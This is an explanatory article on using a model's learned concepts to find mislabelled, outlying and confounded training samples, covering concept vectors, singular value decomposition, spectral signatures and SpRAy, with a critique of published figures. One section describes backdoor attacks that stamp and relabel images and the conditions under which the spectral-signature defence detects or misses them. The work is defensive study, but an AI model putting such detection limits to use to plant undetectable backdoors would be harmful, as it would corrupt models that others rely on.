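# Finding mislabelled, outlying and confounded training samples through the concepts a model has learned

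## What is a bad training sample, and why look for it through a model?

A neural network that classifies pictures learns from a training set of pictures labelled with what they show. During training, the network's internal numbers change until its outputs match the labels, and it comes to represent properties that help with this, called concepts, such as stripes, feathers or a line of text in a corner. Since the concepts come from the training data, people can use them to search that data for samples that taught the network something wrong. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a way to find pictures with wrong labels or misleading content. Other groups apply related methods to heart recordings and to preference pairs, the prompts with one chosen and one rejected response that train language models.

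"Bad sample" is a loose term, though, and a method that finds one kind of bad sample can be useless for another.

### Four faults in one class of pictures

Imagine a dataset of 100 bird species with 1,000 pictures of each, and take the class "kingfisher".

Ten of its pictures show a bee-eater, another brightly coloured bird. These are mislabelled samples. Their recorded label is wrong, and correcting it fixes the sample.

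One picture shows a kingfisher under water, photographed from below in a cloud of bubbles. The label is right, but the picture is an outlier because it looks like none of the other 999 in the class. It is arguably not a fault. Deleting it would do harm, because the network can't learn what a diving kingfisher looks like from any other picture in the class.

Two hundred kingfisher pictures carry a photo agency's watermark in the lower right corner, and no picture of any other species has it. All 200 are correctly labelled and show the bird clearly. A picture drawn at random from the whole dataset has a 1% chance of showing a kingfisher, but a watermarked picture has a 100% chance, so the network can reduce its errors by detecting the watermark. These 200 pictures are confounded samples, and the dataset-wide link between watermark and label is a spurious correlation. The problem comes from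 how the pictures relate to the rest of the data. If the watermark appeared on 200 pictures of every species, it would not help the network identify the species.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, distinguish confounders that are objects with a clear place in the picture, such as rulers and band-aids in photographs of skin, from faint shifts of colour or brightness caused by using different scanners. It isn't always clear what counts as a confounder, for example whether the river behind the bird is part of what "kingfisher" means. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that the answer often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model. They also separate confounded samples from backdoor attacks, in which someone stamps a mark on pictures of other classes and changes their labels. A watermarked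 kingfisher is harder to notice among kingfishers than a sparrow with a red square and the label "kingfisher", because it does belong to the class.

Finally, suppose that none of the 1,000 pictures shows the bird in flight. This selection is biased, and the remedy is to collect pictures of the bird flying. No single picture is wrong, so there is nothing to relabel or delete.

### The horse that could do sums

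A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gives right answers by relying on a spurious correlation. The term comes from Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, said he could calculate, read and spell, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes his tests of the horse in *Clever Hans*. In one, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear, and Hans had to tap the sum, which nobody present knew. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, which made Hans stop tapping.

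Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied the name to trained models. Developers usually measure accuracy on pictures held back from the same collection. If 20% of the held-back kingfishers also carry the logo, a network that relies on the logo will do well on the test, much as Hans did when his questioner knew the answer.

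### Why reading the data is not enough

Checking a million pictures for wrong labels at five seconds each takes about 1,400 hours, which a company could pay for. Anders and colleagues are therefore perhaps a little too strong, for this kind of error, in calling direct manual inspection of today's datasets of millions of samples hopeless. But people rarely inspect even small collections by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that nobody typically looks through all 9,963 pictures of one well-known benchmark. Inspection can also miss problems. An inspector who knows birds will catch the bee-eaters but may think nothing of 200 logos, because a logo matters only if it is missing from the other 99,000 pictures.

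A computer that compares raw pixels can miss what pictures have in common. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a logo of 40 by 20 pixels covers only 1.6% of the area. Two kingfisher pictures with that logo as a watermark differ almost everywhere else, so a pixel comparison will group them by background colour. Moving a picture ten pixels to the left also changes most pixel values but hardly changes what it shows. Text has the same problem, since "the refund arrived" and "the refund never arrived" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. As Anders and colleagues put it, raw data lacks a correspondence to the features the model uses, which are inside the network.

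### Activations and concept vectors

For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 numbers per picture for one late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network. Suppose a layer produced only two, and a picture of a kingfisher gave (3, 6). Neither number needs to mean anything on its own. A common view is that networks represent each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers, and that this lets them hold more concepts than a layer has numbers. A concept vector is such a direction, and the concept grows stronger as the activations move along it.

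*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to find the direction for a concept, called a concept activation vector. A person collects examples with the property and examples without it; some of the paper's experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The person then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the examples with the property.

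*ConEx* (2026) and several other recent methods use a simpler approach. They subtract the average activation of samples without the concept from the average activation of samples with it. Say three watermarked kingfisher images have the activations (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6), and three without the watermark have (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

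To score a new picture with activations a, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which is the dot product:

score = v · a

The picture with activations (3, 6) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6. The watermarked examples average 7.8 and the others 2.8, so the new picture is above the halfway point of 5.3 and is grouped with the watermarked examples. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues rank all the samples in a dataset by this score, so that a person can check the most likely ones first.

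The classifier and the difference of averages can give different directions. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose the logo adds 5 to the first activation, and brightness adds 5 to both. Dark and bright pictures then have activations (0, 0) and (5, 5) without the logo, and (5, 0) and (10, 5) with it. A classifier can cancel the brightness by subtracting the second activation from the first. This direction, (1, −1), perfectly separates the pictures with the logo from those without it. The difference of averages is (5, 0), which is how the logo changes the activations, but along this direction a bright picture without the logo scores the same as a dark picture with it. So the classifier's direction is better here for sorting samples, and the difference of averages is better for describing the concept or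 removing it from the network.

The choice of the comparison set matters at least as much. For the watermark, the *negative* examples should come from the 800 kingfishers without the logo. Random pictures, which Kim and colleagues used, would produce a vector that mixes the logo with the bird, because every watermarked picture also shows a kingfisher. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if the positive and negative sets both represent the class well, the features that properly belong to the class do not affect the boundary and stay out of the vector.

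### Attribution maps and sparse autoencoders

An attribution map shows how much each part of one input contributed to the output. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues use, the contributions add up to the output. If the network's score for "kingfisher" is 10, the map might give 3 to the bird, 1 to the branch, 0 to the water and 6 to the corner with the logo. The corner's high score would be alarming, but someone would have to look at this particular map to notice it. A second weakness, pointed out in *CRAFT* by Fel, Picard and colleagues, is that such maps show which parts of an image influence the model, but not what it detects there. A bright corner could mean that the model is responding to the logo, or just to the patch of sky behind it.

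A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations themselves into parts. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One half, the encoder, computes how much of each feature is present, with most amounts at zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its amount and adds them up, and training brings this sum close to the original list. Suppose the dictionary holds "beak" as (1, 0), "water" as (0, 1) and "watermark" as (0.6, 0.8). Then (3, 6) is 5 parts watermark and 2 parts water:

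5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 6)

Three parts beak and 6 parts water would give the same list. A common training penalty on the total amount is smaller for the first version, which totals 7 rather than 9, so training favors that version. The first version also explains the earlier score of 6.6. The watermark contributed 5, and the water added 1.6 because their directions overlap.

The features don't come with names. *ConceptScope* (2025), a method for describing bias in image datasets, interprets each feature from the pictures that activate it most strongly. If those pictures show ten unrelated birds with the same logo, the feature is easy to name, but naming will often be harder.

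### Chosen concepts and discovered ones

Someone had to suspect the watermark before they could fit a vector to it. Anders and colleagues object more generally that user-defined concepts let people measure the effects of what they expect, but not discover what nobody thought of. Graziani and colleagues compare this limitation to experimenter bias, and add that in fields such as biology or chemistry the relevant concepts may be hard to define. A longer list of concepts helps only to a point, because it is still limited to what the same people think of.

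Concept discovery works from the activations alone. Graziani and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a dataset's activations vary most. Fel and colleagues factorise the activations of many image fragments into a small set of concept vectors and the amount of each in every fragment. Sparse autoencoders are another discovery method. *Position* (2025) accepts that they may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argues that their strength is in discovering unknown ones.

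Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues note that a person must still inspect the discovered directions to see which represent faults, and that there is no guarantee any do. But this inspection has a benefit. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, observe that people scrutinise discovered vectors, because someone has to work out what they mean, but rarely question a vector they fitted themselves. The obvious way to combine the two methods is to use discovery to identify a possible watermark, confirm it on a few dozen pictures, and then fit a vector to find the other pictures that contain it.

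### What the network must have learned

All of this assumes that the network represents the fault. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe how that can fail for a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. The network may never have learned the property, or may encode it in a way that no single direction captures. The probe then performs poorly on new pictures, so the failure can be detected there. It will still classify its own training pictures perfectly, because with thousands of activations and only a hundred pictures, some boundary nearly always fits. The failure is harder to notice if the probe learns something that merely accompanies the property. They trained probes for concepts such as "horse" using, instead of pictures of horses, only scenes that a first probe had mistaken for one. These probes classified test pictures with 74% accuracy on average, against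 81% for ordinary probes. A watermark probe could similarly learn the agency's usual lighting instead of the watermark.

The assumption is safer for some of the four faults than for others. A network is more likely to represent the logo if it was trained on the kingfisher pictures, where the logo predicts the label, than if it was trained on other data. If it doesn't represent the logo, a search through its concepts will find nothing, just as it would in a clean dataset. With the bee-eaters, long training may have taught the network to treat those ten pictures as kingfishers, and then their activations near the output may no longer distinguish them from real kingfishers. The missing pictures of birds in flight have no activations, so at best someone who thinks to check can see that a concept like "spread wings" is weak across the whole class.

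## How does screening for outliers along concept directions work?

Graziani and colleagues find concept vectors in the activations of a training set, then flag the pictures that lie unusually far along them. They reason that ordinary kingfisher pictures, for example, should contain roughly similar amounts of "blue feathers" or "water", so a picture with an extreme amount of a concept is worth checking. They mostly use Inception V3, a common image classifier, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes.

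### Turning activations into directions

The method starts with one layer near the end of the network. For each picture, this layer produces 2,048 small maps, called channels, each showing where the layer responds to something in the picture. Graziani and colleagues average each map, which turns the picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. Averaging makes small marks harder to find. Each map has 64 positions (8 by 8), so a logo that raises one position by 32 raises the average by only 0.5.

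They put the lists side by side in a table Φ, with a row for each channel and a column for each picture. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a product of three others:

Φ = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are new directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Σ contains a singular value for each direction, which measures how much of the data lies along it, and Vᵀ contains each picture's share in each direction.

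Take three pictures and only two channels, with activations (13, 9), (5, 15) and (6, 8). The decomposition gives the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The pictures' dot products with the first direction are 15, 15 and 10, and with the second 5, −5 and 0. These are their coefficients. A direction's singular value is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients, so the two values here are about 23.5 and 7.1. The coefficients lose no information, since they give back the original activations:

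15 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (13, 9)

The first direction in this example mostly captures what the three pictures share, and the second separates them. This is typical of a decomposition done without first subtracting the average picture, and Graziani and colleagues don't mention subtracting it. They describe the directions as following the variance of the data, which is not quite right for the first direction unless they subtracted the average.

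### Ranking the directions for each class

Activations can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the network's answer. Graziani and colleagues therefore rank the directions by their effect on the output. For each picture they compute a gradient, which is how fast the score for a class rises as the activations move along the direction, and multiply it by the picture's coefficient:

g = gradient × coefficient

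If a picture has a coefficient of 15 along "blue feathers", and the kingfisher score has a gradient of 0.2 per unit in that direction, then g is 15 × 0.2 = 3. Either number alone could mislead, because the gradient can be large for a feature that the picture barely contains, and a large coefficient has little effect on the score if the gradient is close to zero.

A direction that matters equally for every class would still rank high everywhere, so they compare each class with all the others:

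zₖ = (gₖ − gₖ⁻) / σₖ⁻

Here gₖ is the average of g over the pictures of class k, and gₖ⁻ and σₖ⁻ are its average and standard deviation over the pictures of all other classes. If g averages 3 over the kingfisher pictures, and has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over the rest, z is 5. The method keeps the directions with the highest z for each class, usually just one.

For classifiers with many classes, the formulas multiply gradient and activation channel by channel, then project the result onto the directions. This is different from projecting both first and then multiplying. For example, with activations (13, 9), a gradient of (1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the formulas give 7.8, while projecting first gives 9. It is hard to tell how much this difference would change the ranking.

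### Splitting the mixed directions

The decomposition does not guarantee that a direction stands for only one concept. The top direction for "police van" responded to tires and police lettering, but also to dogs' chests. Another direction responded to babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

To separate such mixtures, Graziani and colleagues take the pictures with the highest coefficients along a direction and group them by how close their activations are, using a distance threshold to set the number of groups. They then run k-means, a standard clustering method, with that number and discard very small groups, such as those with fewer than five pictures. They use the average activation of each remaining group as a new concept vector. This gave separate vectors for the police lettering and the dog fur, but the new vectors are no longer at right angles to each other.

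They also used the clustering to compare singular directions with single neurons (the network's own channels). Most singular directions produced one cluster, while many neurons produced two or more. This favors the singular directions, though the number of clusters depends on the distance threshold, and two clusters of activations do not necessarily represent two concepts.

Researchers now disagree about how badly single neurons mix concepts, at least in language models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most neurons are readable, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), however, describes neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread. Cammarata also blames the mixed neurons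 of InceptionV1, a predecessor of Inception V3, on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. If that is right, using singular directions instead of single neurons may be less necessary in newer networks.

### Do the directions mean anything?

A person still has to interpret each vector. Graziani and colleagues show where in a picture the concept is strong by multiplying each of the layer's 2,048 maps by the matching entry of the concept vector and adding the results. They display only the fifth of the picture where the concept is strongest.

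Thirty people looked at such fragments for ten classes. Each question showed four fragments from one concept and one from another, and participants picked out the odd one 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Everyone correctly named the concepts they were asked to name, and for every question more than 91% agreed with names that other participants had proposed. Agreement was lower for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal they were seeing. The results are good, but they cover only ten of the 1,000 classes.

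To check whether the network uses the concepts, Graziani and colleagues hid the pixels where a concept was strongest. Hiding the top concept badly hurt recognition of nearly 400 classes, and hiding the top five hurt 962. They acknowledge that covering large parts of a picture would do some damage whatever was there, so they also removed concepts inside the layer by setting the associated weights to zero. Removing the top five this way lowered accuracy on training pictures from 0.920 to 0.785, while zeroing random weights lowered it to 0.89. On test pictures, removing the concepts lowered accuracy from 0.762 to 0.676, while zeroing random weights lowered it to 0.734. I find this second experiment more convincing because it has a proper control.

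### Flagging the extremes

To screen the data, Graziani and colleagues first rotate it by replacing each picture's activations with its coefficients along the singular directions. They then measure the coefficients' spread along each direction with the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values.

Say twelve kingfisher pictures have these coefficients along one direction:

3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 24

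A quarter of the values lie below 6 and a quarter above 10, so the interquartile range runs from 6 to 10, a width of 4. The usual rule extends this range by 1.5 times its width on each side, to 0 and 16, and flags any value outside it. Only the picture with a value of 24 is flagged, and it might be a drawing of a kingfisher among eleven photographs.

Graziani and colleagues describe a different rule, which isolates "10% of the representations that fall outside of the interquartile range". Half of all samples lie outside that range by definition, so this could mean the most extreme 10% of all samples or a tenth of the outer half, which is 5% of all samples. On either reading, the rule flags a fixed share of the data even if nothing is wrong with it, while the usual rule can flag nothing. The documentation for their released code lists functions for finding, displaying and analysing concepts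 but none for flagging samples, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

### What the ImageNet screen found

The screen flagged 23% of the pictures. The network classified the flagged ones with an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the rest. When Graziani and colleagues screened along random neurons or random directions instead, accuracy on the flagged pictures was 0.92.

They show four flagged pictures, each with a different problem:

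| Label | Network's answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel | Comic book | A drawing among photographs |
| Safety pin | Can opener | Very low resolution |
| Shovel | Lawn mower | Both objects are in the picture |
| Ant | Cliff | A close-up of two ants on wood looks like a landscape |

Graziani and colleagues say the last two images contain confounding factors, but neither resembles the watermarked kingfishers. One shows a lawn mower next to a shovel, which makes the label ambiguous, and the other shows ants that are hard to recognise. The network misclassified all four images, so a list of its training-set errors would also have included them. Graziani and colleagues found a more plausible confounder, players' jerseys in pictures of balls, by looking at concept maps, not through the outlier screen.

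The reported counts are inconsistent. Graziani and colleagues equate the flagged 23% with 0.2% of ImageNet, and report that the network misclassified 184 of the flagged pictures, "1.8% of the training set". An appendix states that they analysed one picture in ten, or about 128,000 pictures, but 23% of those would be 2.3% of ImageNet. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, the workshop version by Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), gives the proportion as one picture in a hundred, or about 12,800. "One in ten" is probably an error, because 23% of 12,800 is about 2,900 pictures, which rounds to 0.2% of ImageNet.

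The reported 184 errors still don't match the reported accuracy. An accuracy of 0.90 on 2,900 pictures means about 290 errors. If 184 is correct, accuracy on the flagged pictures was about 0.94, slightly better than on the rest. The 1.8% implies a smaller set of about 10,200 pictures, but even then accuracy would be 0.92. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and whether the main result holds depends on which.

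Even if the 0.90 is right, the screen is weak. The flagged 23% of the pictures would contain about 30% of the network's errors, only a little more than a random 23% would. The random directions are the fairer comparison, and the screen's advantage over them is two percentage points, or about 60 extra errors among 2,900 pictures.

The workshop version adds a test on 1,000 pictures that the network had not trained on. The screen flagged 22% of them, and the network's accuracy was 0.73 on those and 0.78 on the others. That gap amounts to 11 pictures, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The network's average uncertainty score was also somewhat higher on the flagged pictures, at 2.13 against 1.96. The workshop version has no clustering step but reports the same results for the training pictures, so the clustering can't have contributed to those results.

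Above all, nobody counted how many of the flagged pictures were actually faulty. The network's errors are a poor substitute for that count. It may misclassify a difficult picture that is correctly labelled, and when it has memorised a wrong label, as with the bee-eaters, its prediction is counted as correct.

### How many flags arise by chance

Flagging 23% of a dataset sounds like a discovery, but it takes very little to get there. Suppose a rule flags the most extreme 5% of samples along each direction, and the directions are independent. A sample escapes one direction with probability 0.95, so the share flagged along at least one of n directions is

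1 − 0.95ⁿ

Screening along five directions flags 23% of the data, and screening along 20 flags 64%, even if no sample is faulty. The usual rule with the factor of 1.5 is stricter and flags about 0.7% of samples along a direction whose values follow a bell curve. With 100 independent directions, it still flags half the dataset.

Real directions are not independent, so a strange picture will often be extreme along several of them, which lowers the total. Even so, the 23% figure probably depends more on the threshold and the number of directions than on ImageNet, and Graziani and colleagues don't make clear how many directions they used for the screen. A ranking would be more useful, with the pictures that are most extreme relative to chance at the top, so that a person could stop checking once no more faults turned up.

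Judging by the description, Graziani and colleagues seem to have computed the ranges over all classes together, so a picture can be extreme without being unusual for its class. Only about one ImageNet picture in 1,000 shows a zebra, so the most extreme pictures along a direction for stripes may well be ordinary zebras. Computing the ranges separately for each class would avoid this, but a sample of one picture in a hundred leaves about 13 pictures per class, too few to tell much about what is unusual.

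### Outliers for one concept at a time

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, look for outliers within a single concept. They fit a separate vector for "cat" to each picture, rather than one vector to many pictures. This requires a mask that marks which pixels belong to the cat. They choose a weight for each channel so that the weighted sum of the channel maps matches the mask as closely as possible. These weights make up the vector, which describes what distinguishes this cat from this background in terms of the network's own features.

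A picture's outlier score is the sum of the distances from its vector v to the vectors v′ of all other pictures of the same concept:

score(v) = Σ ‖v − v′‖

If three cat pictures lie at a distance of 1 from one another and a fourth lies at a distance of 5 from each of them, the first three each score 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 and the fourth scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Since the method compares pictures only within a concept, a typical cat can't become an outlier just because cats are rare in the dataset.

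Mikriukov and colleagues applied this to six networks, using two public collections of everyday scenes and 165 pictures of capybaras, an animal the networks had not trained on. Some of the highest-scoring pictures had broken masks, such as a capybara with only its contour marked. Others showed too little of the object, such as a hand labelled "person", were blurred, or had unusual surroundings. Only the broken masks are clearly annotation faults, but someone can fix them immediately. Mikriukov and colleagues also looked for overlap between concepts and found image regions labelled both "car" and "truck".

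Their own findings imply that the score can rank normal pictures as outliers when those pictures belong to a small group. In the object detectors they studied, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Suppose a dataset has 90 near cars and 10 distant ones, with a distance of 1 between cars in the same group and 10 between cars in different groups. A near car scores 89 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 189, and a distant car scores 9 × 1 + 90 × 10 = 909. All ten distant cars would be at the top of the list with nothing wrong with them, like the diving kingfisher. Clustering the vectors first and scoring each picture within its group would help, provided the groups are large enough.

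The fit can also fail. In the last layer of one network, it failed for about 10% of the pictures, often because the object was very small. A badly fitted vector could make an ordinary picture look like an outlier. Mikriukov and colleagues support the outlier search only with examples, and they do not establish whether the outliers are also the pictures that the networks get wrong.

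## Why are confounded samples often not outliers, and how can they be found?

An outlier search can easily miss the 200 watermarked kingfisher images, because each has 199 others like it and so may not be unusual.

Anders and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. In one version, they created confounded samples by adding a small patch to 25% of the airplanes without changing the labels. In the other, they added the patch to 10% of all pictures and labelled these "airplane" regardless of what they showed, as in a backdoor attack. They applied the same outlier score to both versions and measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random patched picture scores higher than a random unpatched one. The area was 1.0 for the relabelled pictures, which is perfect separation, but barely above the chance level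 of 0.5 for the confounded ones.

### An outlier score made for backdoors

The score is called a spectral signature. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed it to find pictures that an attacker has marked and relabelled. They take one class at a time, record the activations a of each picture at a late layer, and subtract the class average m. Singular value decomposition then gives the direction v along which the class varies most. The score is the squared distance from the average along that one direction:

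score = ((a − m) · v)²

They remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as they think the attacker could have marked, and retrain the network.

This works well on the attacks tested. In one test, 500 marked pictures of another class were labelled "bird", and the trained network classified 89.8% of marked test pictures as birds. Removal left 7 of the 500 in the training set, and retraining reduced the rate to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without the marked pictures. With only 250 marked pictures, 57 remained after removal. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the mark is too faint there and only the network's training amplifies it.

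*SCRUB-FL* (2026), which describes a way of making networks unlearn backdoors, still uses this method, flagging samples whose projection is far above the average. But it doesn't square the projection, which means someone must decide which end of v is suspicious, since the decomposition doesn't fix the sign of v.

### How far a marked sample lies from the average

Suppose a share p of the class has a mark that shifts the activations by a distance d along one direction. If the clean samples average 0 along this direction, the marked samples average d and the whole class averages pd. A typical marked sample then lies (1 − p)d from the class average, and a typical clean sample lies pd from it.

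With 200 watermarks among 1,000 kingfishers, p is 0.2, and the marked pictures lie four times as far from the average as the clean ones (0.8d against 0.2d). With 700 watermarks, the marked pictures lie at 0.3d and the clean ones at 0.7d, so the clean pictures get the higher outlier score, as they do whenever p is above one half. Deleting them would make the confounding worse, because the watermark would predict the label even more reliably in the remaining pictures.

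This doesn't explain the patch experiment. With a patch on 25% of the airplanes, the confounded pictures should lie three times as far out as the others, but the score barely detected them. In the relabelled version, about 5,000 pictures had the patch, and about 500 of those were already airplanes. The class "airplane" then had about 4,500 clean pictures and 5,000 patched ones, so p was about 0.53 and the patched pictures should have been slightly closer to the average. Based on distance alone, we would expect nearly the reverse of what happened.

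### When the score looks in the wrong direction

The missing piece is that nobody tells the score which direction the mark lies in. It uses the direction of greatest variation, whatever that happens to be. The mark adds to the variance along its own direction, and the amount follows from the two distances above:

p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The mark determines the leading direction only if this extra variance makes the class vary more along the mark's direction than along any other.

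Suppose airplane pictures vary most between sky and runway backgrounds, with a variance of 4, and the variance along the patch's direction would be 1 without any patches. A patch that shifts 25% of the pictures by d along its direction adds 0.19d². If d is 3, the variance along the patch's direction is about 2.7. This is less than 4, so the leading direction is still sky against runway, and the score ranks the airplanes by background. If patched and unpatched pictures have the same mix of backgrounds, the area under the curve is 0.5.

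In these activations, the two groups are three standard deviations apart along the patch's direction, so a cut halfway between them would sort about 93% of the pictures correctly if each group follows a bell curve. The score fails because it doesn't use that direction. If d is 6, the total rises to about 7.8, the patch's direction becomes the leading one, and the same score works.

Much therefore depends on d, which is a property of the network and not of the picture. The share matters less, since the extra variance is 0.25d² in the relabelled version and 0.19d² in the confounded one. Anders and colleagues explain the gap by how much correct classification depends on the patch. When a frog is labelled "airplane", the patch is the only cue from which the network can get the label right, so training tends to make the patch's effect on the activations large. A patched airplane also has wings,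 so the network can classify it quite well without the patch. The relabelled frogs and ships probably also differ from airplanes in ways unrelated to the patch, which would push the two groups further apart.

That explains a large d, but it doesn't fully explain an area of exactly 1.0, because with p at 0.53 the squared score should still place the patched pictures a little below the others. A signed score would avoid this, since the two groups lie on opposite sides of the average. The real activations may also be more complicated than a single shift along one line.

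Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which their score is sure to work. The mark must be on fewer than half the samples, and its shift must satisfy

d² ≥ 6σ² / p

where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. With a variance of 4, a mark on 25% of a class needs a shift of about 9.8, and a mark on 1% needs about 49. They chose the constant 6 for convenience, so smaller shifts can be enough, as in the example with d = 6. But the dependence on p is real, and a rare mark has to be very strong to show up this way.

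They also tried to break the method by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to raise the natural variation, and gave marked cars that label. Filtering by the score still removed every marked car in all eight tests. This is reassuring for backdoors, where the network has to rely on the mark, but it provides little evidence about watermarks on real kingfishers.

An obvious fix is to use more than one direction. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that the leading direction was not always enough, so it used the top ten and scored each sample by its distance from the average across those ten. In the airplane example with d = 3, using the top two directions gives clean pictures an average squared score of 5.6 and patched ones 10.1, which is much better than a tie. However, unusual backgrounds still count towards the score, and each added direction brings in more of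 that variation.

### Grouping pictures by what the network used

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, looks for groups of similar attribution maps instead of measuring how far each sample's activations are from an average. Unlike activations, the maps leave out backgrounds that have no effect on the answer. If the network recognises 200 kingfishers by the watermark and 800 by the bird, 200 maps are bright in the corner and 800 in the middle, and it doesn't matter much which group is larger.

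The first step is to compute a map for every picture of a class and shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the rest and makes the comparison less sensitive to details. The second is to measure how similar each pair of maps is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives a common formula for maps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

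The user chooses the width σ. If σ is 1, two maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. Usually each map keeps only its similarities to its nearest neighbours, and the rest are set to zero. This gives a graph in which every picture is a point and similar pictures are joined.

The third step, the spectral embedding, turns this graph into a few coordinates per picture. It uses the table

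L = I − D⁻¹S

where S holds the similarities, D holds each picture's total similarity to all others, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list with one number per picture that L merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is zero, each picture's number equals the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. The numbers must then be the same throughout any group of connected pictures, while two unconnected groups can have different ones.

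Suppose three kingfisher pictures have a bright bird in their maps and two have a bright corner. If the similarity is 1 between different pictures in the same group and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The two zeros mean that there are two separate groups, and their eigenvectors can be written as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Each picture's coordinates are its entries in these two eigenvectors, so the first three pictures are at (1, 0) and the last two are at (0, 1), and any clustering method can tell them apart. Real groups have some similarity to each other, so the second eigenvalue is only close to zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore look for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next, and use its position to estimate the number of groups.

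The last step is to cluster the pictures by their coordinates and show the clusters to a person. For the class "horse" in a public benchmark, this gave four clusters. In one, the model relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a line of text naming the picture's source; one cluster had upright pictures and the other had wide ones.

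Comparing maps position by position has a limit, which is visible in how the source text split into two clusters. The same mark in two places can look like two strategies, and a mark that moves around freely may not form a cluster at all. A colour cast is another problem because it isn't confined to one place, so it overlaps with everything else in the picture. Attribution scores from an inner layer can help with both problems, because they can record how much each channel contributed without recording where.

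Later work has applied SpRAy to images other than photographs of horses, such as brain scans in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025).

### Which classes to open first

On a benchmark with 1,000 classes, SpRAy can easily produce several thousand clusters, too many for a person to study carefully. Anders and colleagues add a separability score, τ, to rank the classes. Like Fisher's discriminant analysis, it compares the distance between clusters with the spread within each one, so τ is high when clusters are tight and far apart. A person can then inspect the classes with the highest scores first.

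Anders and colleagues tested the score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after colouring digits so that colour correlated with the label. The method works in a simple case. When the reproducibility study coloured half of the zeros red and left the other digits white, the zeros formed two clear clusters, one recognised by colour and one by shape. But in the test by Anders and colleagues, the score missed some classes where the network used colour.

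A low score therefore doesn't rule out a confound in a class. The score can be low, for example, because the network uses the same wrong cue in every image of the class. If all 1,000 kingfisher images had the watermark, all 1,000 maps could be bright in the corner, and there would be no separate clusters to find.

To check the score on real data, they examined the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Including random classes was sensible because most classes are in the middle of the range, and the 40 extreme classes alone would have made the score look better than it is. The text gives no area under the curve for ImageNet, so it is hard to say how far down the list someone would have to go to find most of the faults.

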